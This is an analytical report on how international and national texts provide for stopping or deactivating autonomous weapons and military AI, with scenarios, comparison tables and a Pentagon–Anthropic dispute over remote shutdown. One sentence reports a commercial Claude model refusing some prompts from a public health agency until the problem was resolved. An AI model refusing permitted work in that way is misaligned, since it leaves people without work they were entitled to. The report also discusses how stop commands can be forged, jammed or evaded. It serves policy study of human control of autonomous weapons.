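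| British directive JSP 936 | Yes, if it uses AI | Yes | Yes, if it uses AI |
| French ethics opinion of 2021 | Yes | No | Yes, if it can kill |
| China's 2022 proposal | Yes, though the ban would rarely apply | No | Yes, though the ban would rarely apply |
| Russia's 2025 paper | Yes, if it uses AI | Probably, as military equipment | Yes, if it uses AI |
| Red Cross proposals | Yes | No | Yes |
| UN expert group's text of 2026 | Yes | Open to dispute | Yes, if it can kill |

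The condition "if it uses AI" excludes some important weapons. For example, the AI principles may not apply to a missile battery that fires automatically by following fixed rules. The Pentagon's weapons directive does apply to it, because the directive covers any weapon that can select and engage targets on its own, whatever software it runs.

### A munition that loses its data link

Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition to search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, and jamming cuts its data link after 30 minutes.

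Before launch, stopping the munition means leaving it in its launcher. The Pentagon's senior reviews, Japan's project reviews and the legal review of new weapons all happen earlier, and any of them could keep a model without an abort command out of service. If another munition of the same model has already attacked a weather radar, the British directive might require the ministry to withdraw the model. The American principle is less useful at this stage because it covers deployed systems that show unintended behaviour, and a munition in its launcher has not shown any.

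While the link works, the crew can send an abort command. The munition then has to pull up and fly elsewhere, perhaps back to its crew or to an empty field where its warhead can explode safely. This ability to abort satisfies nearly every wording, although it does not meet China's "at any time" in the last moments of a dive. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also applies in full, even on the narrow British reading, because the crew has a practical way to fulfil it.

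Once the link fails, the crew cannot command the munition, and the only way to stop it from outside is to shoot it down. The American and NATO principles apply when a system shows unintended behaviour, but if the munition was designed to keep searching when jammed, it is behaving as intended. Its behaviour becomes unintended only when it picks the wrong target, and by then no command can reach it.

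Built-in mechanisms still work without a link. The two in the table are a timer that destroys the munition after nine hours and a self-destruct mechanism that activates when the munition loses contact.

| Text | Does the timer satisfy it? | Does self-destruction on losing contact satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(b) | No, because it cannot respond to new information | No, though it may end the attack anyway |
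| American and NATO principles | Doubtful, because it ignores how the munition behaves | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Pentagon weapons directive | Yes for the time limit, if the commander intended nine hours | Yes for the time limit, once the link is lost |
| Political Declaration | Yes, if the state considers it appropriate | Yes, on the same condition |
| French ethics opinion | Only the requirement for a time limit | Yes, as one of the suggested means of control |
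| China's "acceptable" class | No, because people cannot suspend the weapon early | No |
| Red Cross proposal of 2024 | Yes, as a fallback with its own back-up | Yes, on the same terms |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | Yes | Yes |
| UN chair's wording, 1 September 2026 | Doubtful, because nine hours is hardly "timely" | Probably |

Self-destruction on losing contact looks better than a timer in several rows, but it is harder to design well. A hill can block a radio signal for a few seconds, so engineers would need to build in a delay. A munition that flies at 50 metres a second and waits 60 seconds before destroying itself covers three kilometres and could complete a dive onto a target. A shorter delay reduces this danger but wastes more munitions.

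Limits on area have a different weakness. The December draft by the GGE on LAWS would have states confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter, but a munition can stay inside one only if it can determine its position. If it relies on satellite navigation, the enemy may be able to jam that as well as the data link. A timer is less precise but more dependable, because it requires only a clock.

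### Software that recommends the wrong targets

Suppose a headquarters uses software that analyses drone footage and phone records and recommends 100 buildings a day as likely weapons stores. Armed forces already use roughly similar software. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, discuss Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System, and note that officers formally approve or veto each target.

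That approval is the main reason texts on autonomous weapons leave out target-recommendation software. General texts on military AI include it, but the American principle requires only the ability to stop it, the British directive requires its withdrawal if it misbehaves, and the latest REAIM text requires neither. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. Target-recommendation software is one subject that neither discussion fully covers.

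It is also unclear when bad recommendations amount to unintended behaviour. Küsters and Conradie cite Jessica Dorsey, a professor at Utrecht, who says that only about 90% of the targets AI identified for Israel's forces were legitimate. If an army knew about a 10% error rate and accepted it when it bought the software, then ten wrong buildings out of 100 recommended each day would arguably be intended performance. The American trigger would apply only if the error rate rose, say to 20%.

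Switching the software off is physically easy. Staff can close the program, administrators can block accounts or shut down the servers, and there is no live warhead to divert to a safe place. But by then the software's recommendations have already spread. If an officer discovers the fault after staff have approved 60 buildings and crews have struck 20 of them, the other 40 are already in flight plans, artillery target lists and other units' databases. At an error rate of 20%, about eight of those 40 are wrong, and staff don't know which ones.

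Switching off the software does not remove the 40 buildings from those plans. Someone has to trace every plan that used the software, suspend the strikes and check the buildings by other means. A commander might argue that the duty under Article 57(2)(b) has not arisen, because a general fault in the software does not make it apparent that any particular building is civilian. It would be more cautious to suspend all 40 strikes, as NATO suspended its attack on the convoy in 1999 once planners had doubts. If a crew has already launched a munition at one of the buildings, whether that strike can be stopped depends on the munition's data link.

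Someone also has to notice the fault, and Küsters and Conradie doubt that officers reliably will. They argue that language models worsen people's tendency to trust machines too much, because the models present mistakes in fluent, confident prose. Their evidence from real wars comes largely from investigative reporting, which can show that such failures are plausible but is less suited to measuring how common they are.

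### Can the supplier switch it off?

The best public evidence on whether a company can remotely disable software it has supplied to a military comes from a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans from its terms of use. On 27 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

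The government argued that Anthropic might "attempt to disable its technology" or alter a model's behaviour during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no kill switch for its models once the Pentagon had deployed them.

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. Once the company has provided a model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask. A monitoring tool in the government version records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the tool cannot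 intervene. The restriction on autonomous warfare is purely contractual, so Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

Much of this evidence came from Anthropic's own head of public sector, but the government, which had good reason to contradict it, instead backed away from its claim about backdoor access. The finding does not extend to other suppliers, or even to every version of Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can sometimes intervene in real time, and in 2025 it refused some prompts from an American public health agency until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. A supplier's power to interfere therefore depends on where the model runs and which safeguards come with it. Parloff, who covered the summary-judgment hearing for Lawfare, reports that a similar suit under a different statute was pending in another court at the time.

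A supplier without access also cannot repair a faulty model remotely. According to the order, Anthropic has to train a new Claude model rather than update the existing one like ordinary software, and the department and cloud providers then test the new model before use. If a deployed model that its supplier could not access started to recommend the wrong buildings, the armed forces would have to stop using it themselves. The supplier might not know about the problem unless the armed forces reported it.

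The dispute also gives some idea of how long it takes to remove a model. After President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, the federal personnel office blocked access immediately, and a week later the Treasury no longer had the models. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove them from all systems and networks. The work might have gone faster in an emergency, since the 180 days were a deadline and the orders, which the judge found unlawful, were not a response to a malfunction. Blocking an account is still quicker than finding every product into which contractors have built a model.

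### When supporting software counts as part of a weapon

The UN expert group's final text could bring some of this software under rules for weapons. Paragraph 25 defines an autonomous weapon as a "combination" of at least one weapon and technological components, all "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group's provisional wording of November 2024, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) quoted, was "an integrated combination", and later drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated".

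In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, October 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the change of wording matters. The old wording suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate. That excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network, one sensor may spot a target, an analysis program may confirm it and a launcher may attack it, and an hour later different machines may do the same jobs. What counts as the weapon system would then change with the circumstances, and people might not be able to determine it in advance.

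The group's chair said that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old one. Sari doubts this, and notes that the word "capable" widens the description further. Read literally, the description could cover a sensor or program just because it might contribute to an autonomous attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I might then have to include it in their legal reviews of new weapons. Sari does not claim that the group intended this, and the text is not a treaty. Still, the question is likely to come up again in any future negotiations.

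Whether the software that recommends buildings as targets is part of an autonomous weapon probably depends on how it connects to a weapon. If it produces a list that officers check and pass to a pilot, the software and aircraft cannot attack without people. If it sends coordinates straight to a launcher, and the officers' approval is a setting that someone can turn off, the software and launcher can attack without the officers. On Sari's reading, the software could then be part of an autonomous weapon even while the officers are still approving targets.

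Any deactivation clause in the text would then cover the software but might not specify which component to deactivate. Disarming the launcher would stop the weapon, but the software could send the same wrong coordinates to another launcher. Shutting down the software would prevent this but would not recall a missile in flight.

### An air-defence network that outpaces its crew

Suppose three radars, a command computer and four launchers protect a port. Ten missiles and drones approach each minute, and the computer fires at each of them. The crew needs ten seconds to check a target, so it can check only six of the ten. Then one radar starts to label an airliner as a missile.

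The UN expert group's text may cover the network even if its designers meant it only to destroy uncrewed missiles. The text applies to systems based on their capabilities rather than their intended purpose, and a network that can shoot down an airliner can kill people.

The network might well count as operator-supervised under the Pentagon's directive, because a crew that can follow only six of its ten shots a minute can still press a button to hold fire. But because the other four shots would go unchecked, the crew could only judge the network as a whole.

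The crew can send the launchers a hold-fire command, although interceptors already in the air may continue unless they can self-destruct. It can also approve each shot by hand, block the network from firing into the airliner's sector, disconnect the faulty radar or switch everything off. Each option leaves the port exposed to a different degree.

For a rough comparison, assume the attack lasts six minutes, the network destroys nine out of ten targets it fires at, one threat in five comes through the airliner's sector, and the crew's measure lasts two minutes.

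| What the crew does for two minutes | Missiles and drones that reach the port |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Closes the airliner's sector | About 10 |
| Approves each shot by hand | About 13 |
| Switches the network off | 24 |

Closing the sector protects the airliner and weakens the port's defence much less than a complete shutdown would. NATO's wording clearly allows this because it doesn't specify which step to take. The American principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate the network but does not oblige the crew to use it. The British directive is harder to reconcile with closing only the sector, because a system behaving outside acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use", which could be read as an order to shut down in the middle of an attack. However, its general rule is to halt systems "in a safe manner", which gives a commander good grounds to close the sector first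 and withdraw the network after the attack.

The ICRC's position also allows a partial stop. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said on 1 September that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon system directly. For the port, that might mean barring automatic fire along known airliner routes before the battle starts, when the crew has time to think.

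### One unit, one software version or the whole fleet

The American principle and the Political Declaration mention disengaging or deactivating "deployed systems", but neither specifies whether a system is the network at one port, a version of the software or the whole fleet. If 12 ports used the same software and all 12 networks would make the same mistake about the airliner, it would be unclear from either text whether the system to deactivate was one network or all 12.

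If the crew at the first port switches off its network, the other 11 still have the fault. Read literally, the American principle does not yet apply to them, because they have not shown any unintended behaviour. Waiting until each had fired at an airliner would make little sense, so the principle works better if "system" includes every unit with the same fault.

Engineers could instead return all 12 networks to the previous version of the software. This would keep the ports defended, but the older version might not recognise newer missiles, and installing it would take time. The change might also need a legal review. Under the December draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and returning to an older version could have that effect.

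Withdrawing the whole fleet removes the fault most reliably, but leaves 12 ports without their main defence. The crew at the first port probably has no authority to order a withdrawal or to change the software elsewhere. The crew can hold fire at its own port within seconds, but a headquarters that may not yet know about the airliner must decide what to do at the other 11.

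## Where the texts agree, differ and say nothing

The crew that holds fire at one port and the headquarters that decides about the other 11 both need to know what should make them act, who may act and how quickly. The table compares how far each text specifies these three points. "None" means that the text's stopping provision does not cover the point. The last six texts have no stopping provision.

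| Text | Verb | Trigger | Who or what stops the system | Time requirement | Force of the wording | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57(2)(b), 1977 | "cancelled or suspended" | Target proves not to be military or has special protection, or civilian harm would be excessive | None named | None | "shall" | Treaty |
| US governable principle, 2020 | "disengage or deactivate" | Unintended behaviour | None named | None | "will design and engineer" | Ministry policy; internal order for AI in weapons since 2023 |
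| Pentagon weapons directive, 2023 | "terminate the engagement"; "deactivate" functions | Weapon cannot finish within its limits; none for deactivating functions | The weapon; trained operators for functions | The commander's time limit | "will" | Internal order |
| NATO principle, 2021 | Take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" | Unintended behaviour | None named | None | Allies "commit to ensuring" | Political commitment |
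| Political Declaration, November 2023 | "disengaging or deactivating", as an example | Unintended behaviour | None named | None | "should" | Political commitment |
| British directive JSP 936, 2024 | "halted"; "taken out of use" | Unacceptable ethical risk, or behaviour outside acceptable bounds | None named | None | "must" | Internal order |
| French ethics opinion, 2021 | Cancel a mission; emergency deactivation | None | Chain of command cancels; none named for deactivation | None | Recommended; deactivation only if appropriate | Advice to the minister |
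| China's paper, 2022 | "terminate"; "suspended" | None | "human beings", for acceptable weapons | "at any time", for acceptable weapons | "can be suspended" | Proposal |
| Russia's papers, 2024 and 2025 | Deactivation; "emergency termination" | None | An operator or "upper-level control system" | "Timely", in a list of possible means | "should", "can" and "could" | Statement of views |
| Red Cross proposal, 2024 | Intervene; deactivate; self-destruct as a fallback | None for deactivation; back-up acts once the weapon has no military purpose | Users; the weapon itself for the fallback | Timely intervention | "to the maximum extent feasible" | Proposal |
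| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | "deactivated" and/or self-destruct, self-deactivate or self-neutralize | None | None named | "timely", for deactivation only | "should" | Superseded draft |
| UN chair's wording, 1 September 2026 | "deactivated or neutralized" | None | None named | "timely" | "can" | Draft; unclear whether the final report kept it |
| UN guiding principles, 2019 | None | None | None | None | No clause | Non-binding |
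| Australia's system of control, 2019 | None | None | None | None | No clause | National position paper |
| British principles, 2022 | None | None | None | None | No clause | Ministry policy |
| Japan's review requirements, 2025 | None | None | None | None | No clause | Ministry guideline |
| REAIM texts, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | None | None | None | None | No clause | Non-binding |
| General Assembly resolution 80/57, 2025 | None | None | None | None | No clause | Recommendation |

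None of the 12 stopping provisions sets a response time in seconds or minutes. The firmest verbs, "must" and "will", appear mostly in internal orders that bind one ministry, which can rewrite them. The non-binding texts backed by the most governments use "should" or have no stopping clause. Article 57 is the only provision that is both firmly worded and binding on many states, but it governs how people conduct attacks and sets no requirements for what a machine must be able to do.

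### The families of texts

The Pentagon's principle, NATO's version and the Political Declaration all treat stopping a system as a remedy for unintended behaviour. The requirement became looser as more governments accepted it. The Pentagon's principle calls for an ability to disengage or deactivate systems, NATO's version for an ability to take some step, and the Political Declaration for a safeguard of each state's choosing. JSP 936 also concerns systems that behave badly, but its test is whether they stay within the ministry's acceptable bounds rather than whether they behave as intended.

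A humanitarian-law group of texts includes Article 57(2)(b) and the Red Cross proposals. These cover cases where the weapon works properly but the attack turns out to be unlawful, often because conditions on the ground have changed. The group also includes the clause on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement that the American delegation proposed in Geneva in September 2026, so the United States has drafted provisions in both groups. The UN drafts contain neither trigger and call only for weapons that can be deactivated.

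China's 2022 paper defines a banned class of weapons partly by the fact that they cannot be stopped. A weapon with an abort command therefore falls outside that class, whereas under most other texts the command helps the weapon meet a requirement.

The six texts at the bottom of the table deal with human control, judgement or responsibility but do not mention stopping a system. A government can satisfy most of them through limits that a commander sets before launch.

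Three texts don't fit well into any of these groups. The Pentagon's directive links stopping a system to the limits of its mission, the French opinion links it mainly to the authority of commanders, and Russia's papers list deactivation as one of several means of control.

### When a weapon works and people still need to stop it

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack any enemy artillery it finds in a valley until six o'clock. At four, the two sides agree to a ceasefire that takes effect immediately. At half past four, the munition correctly identifies an enemy gun and begins its dive. No civilians are nearby, but the strike would break the ceasefire and might restart the fighting.

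The munition is working as intended. It is inside its area, within its time limit and attacking what the commander sent it to attack, so it meets none of the triggers in the American and NATO texts, the Pentagon's directive or JSP 936. Article 57(2)(b) probably does not require the crew to call off the dive either, because the gun is still a military target. If families fleeing the valley had taken shelter beside the gun, the article could well require the crew to stop, even though the munition would still be working as intended.

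Whether anyone can stop the strike depends on what the engineers built. An abort command works whatever the crew's reason for sending it. But the American principle does not specify who or what performs the stop, so a programme could rely on software that shuts the munition down only when it detects a malfunction. At half past four it would detect none and would not stop the strike. A narrow trigger can therefore lead engineers to build a mechanism that is no use in a ceasefire.

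In this respect a provision without a trigger is better. The UN chair's wording, the Red Cross proposal and the French recommendation on cancelling missions do not depend on a fault. The disadvantage is that such provisions give people the ability to stop something without obliging anyone to use it. Of the texts in the table, only Article 57 and JSP 936 oblige people to stop something under particular conditions.

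### What comparative studies add

Liivoja's comparison of seven sets of principles supports the first grouping, because only the three sets in that grouping had a separate measure on stopping a system. The comparison does not test the other groupings, because it included no Chinese, Russian, French or Red Cross texts.

*Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger) summarises Dutch, Emirati, Singaporean and Chinese approaches from a conference that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held in March 2025. Singapore's principles require military AI to be responsible, reliable, robust and safe, and Dutch testing aims for safety, reliability and transparency. A munition could work well in all these respects and still break a ceasefire. Sorting the texts by country would be misleading, since the Netherlands backs the REAIM texts, which have no stopping clause, as well as NATO's principle.

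*Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) reports how 47 experts, including lawyers, soldiers, engineers, academics and campaigners from six continents, would strengthen people's role in using military AI. One recommendation was that operators learn to slow down, override or deactivate a system that is not performing as expected. This is very close to the American condition for stopping a system, so the link between stopping and faults may come as much from ordinary engineering habits as from American drafting.

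The experts also went further than most of the texts by wanting armed forces to decide in advance who is responsible for terminating a system, and to keep an option to recall weapons in use. The study is qualitative and its participants spoke only for themselves, so it is better evidence of what specialists think is missing than of what armed forces do.

### Seven gaps

The texts leave much the same practical matters open, although a few of them contain part of a solution.

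No text sets a response time, so "timely" could mean two seconds or two hours. The experts in Nadibaidze's study would instead restrict the system's speed so that people have time to assess and override it. They allowed an exception when speed is critical, such as in defence against a fast incoming threat. A rule like this would suit loitering munitions, which often don't need to act quickly, and would exempt missile defence.

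The texts also do not set a minimum reliability rate for stop functions. Arms control law has set such rates before, as the 1996 mine protocol did for self-destruct mechanisms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text from the Geneva talks no longer refers to reliability.

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for tests that include realistic simulations of operational use, and Pentagon reviewers verify that operators have clear procedures for deactivating functions. Neither the draft nor the Pentagon policy requires anyone to measure how often a stop command succeeds. A required reliability figure would determine how much testing an army has to do. If an abort command works in all of 29 trials, the army can be about 95% confident that it works at least 90% of the time under those conditions. To be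 equally confident that it works at least 99% of the time, the army needs about 300 trials without a failure, and for 99.9% it needs about 3,000. A successful abort leaves the munition intact, so the trials need not use up thousands of drones, but the army would have to repeat them with jamming and with tired crews.

The texts cover lost communications better than the other six matters, but their solutions conflict. Under the French doctrine centre's definitions, a weapon that has lost contact can only follow its last orders, which may include completing its attack. The Red Cross proposes self-destruction or self-neutralization for weapons that do not let people intervene in time. An officer who knows only that an ally's munition has lost its link cannot tell from these texts what the munition will do next.

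An enemy who can imitate the stop command could disable a whole swarm. An attacker might also block the real command or corrupt the software that obeys it. Joanna Bryson, one of the experts in Nadibaidze's study, warned that after a cyberattack "the performance of the system can utterly change from one day to the next". The Pentagon's directive requires weapons in general to be protected against tampering and cyberattack, and one of the UN's 2019 principles covers cyber security, but none of the stopping provisions requires a weapon to verify who sent the command.

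The texts give even less attention to who may restart a system. Article 57 provides for suspending an attack, which implies that someone may resume it, but does not specify who decides. JSP 936 keeps a withdrawn system out of use until a review, and the Pentagon requires new approvals after substantial changes. Those rules suit systems in a depot. If a crew has just aborted a munition's dive and it has fuel for two more hours, the crew may not know whether the fault was in the camera, the software or their own reading of the screen. None of the texts specifies whether they must find out before letting the munition search again.

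The last gap is coordination between countries. If a Dutch unit sees an American munition heading towards its vehicles, NATO's principle commits both countries to having some means of intervening, but it does not give the Dutch unit a command that the munition will respond to or a contact who can send one. None of the stopping provisions gives adversaries even a way to warn each other. A warning would have to go through something like the planned incident channel between China and the United States.

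Afina and Mannsperger describe two obstacles to closer coordination. China sees trust as scarce and partly blames export controls, while Singapore points to delegations' inconsistent terms. The table supports Singapore's point, since its 12 stopping provisions use at least eight different verbs and most of the texts define none of them.

### Should one binding rule apply to every state?

A uniform rule might require every autonomous weapon to have a tested way for people to stop it after launch. No government has proposed exactly this, but states' positions in Geneva show how they would probably argue.

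The first argument for such a rule is that the provisions in the table vary. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Austria's warning that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's chair, told Reuters (2026) that technology would overtake states if they waited. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states backed binding rules by the midpoint of the November review conference, though they may not all want a stopping clause.

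On 3 September, In den Bosch explained why he had deleted the paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons. According to the UN transcript, some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already bind states. A clause on stopping attacks faces the same difficulty. If a non-binding text says that people "should" be able to call off an attack, a government could cite it to argue that the existing duty to cancel or suspend attacks is weaker than it is. A treaty could avoid this problem by using "shall".

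The United States and Russia reply that existing law is enough, but lawyers disagree about whether the duty to cancel an attack requires anything of a system's design. A stronger form of the objection is that a new clause could weaken existing duties. If it required a means of stopping only "as far as feasible", a government might claim that the treaty had relaxed its older duties. A sentence preserving those duties would remove most of this risk.

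Jamming is a more serious difficulty, because no rule can guarantee that a command gets through. A rule could instead require a weapon to do something safe when it loses contact, such as returning to its crew. But then an enemy with enough jammers could make every munition turn back, and armies buy autonomous weapons partly so that jamming won't stop them. States that expect heavy jamming would probably resist this requirement the most.

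Fitting a receiver to a munition that has none also gives an enemy a new way to interfere with it. Engineers can limit the damage by encrypting the channel and letting it carry only an abort command. If an enemy forged that command, the army would usually lose one munition. A forged stop command to an air-defence battery could leave a town or a ship undefended, so the battery's designers might accept stop commands only from a wired console.

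Speed is a good argument against requiring that operators be able to stop a weapon at every moment, but a weaker one against requiring that they be able to stop it at all. Afina and Mannsperger mention the Goalkeeper, a largely autonomous gun on Dutch warships that targets incoming missiles. A crew may have no time to judge each shot, but a rule could require that they be able to hold fire before and between attacks. The Goalkeeper runs on an optimisation algorithm that does not count as AI, so a rule limited to AI weapons would not cover it.

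Turkey said in September that nothing in the Geneva report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to the UN transcript. Testing a stop function need not involve any of these, because an inspector could watch an operator give the order and time the drone's response. The results would still be sensitive. If an enemy learned that a munition destroys itself after 60 seconds without contact, it could trigger this by jamming the link for slightly longer. A treaty could let states keep such figures secret as long as they set and recorded them, but other countries would then have to trust that they had done so.

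Governments that reject a treaty can still demand a stop function when they buy weapons. SIPRI presented a report on military procurement at the Geneva talks in March 2026, and the event notice on the UNODA page describes procurement as the stage at which armed forces specify how people and machines will interact. One expert in Nadibaidze's study wanted contracts that let users demand changes at no extra cost if a system drifts in ways that reduce human control. A contract can also set a response time and a maximum failure rate, and let the buyer refuse weapons that don't meet them. But a contract covers only the weapons that one government buys, and civilians in a war zone are also at risk from the other side's weapons.
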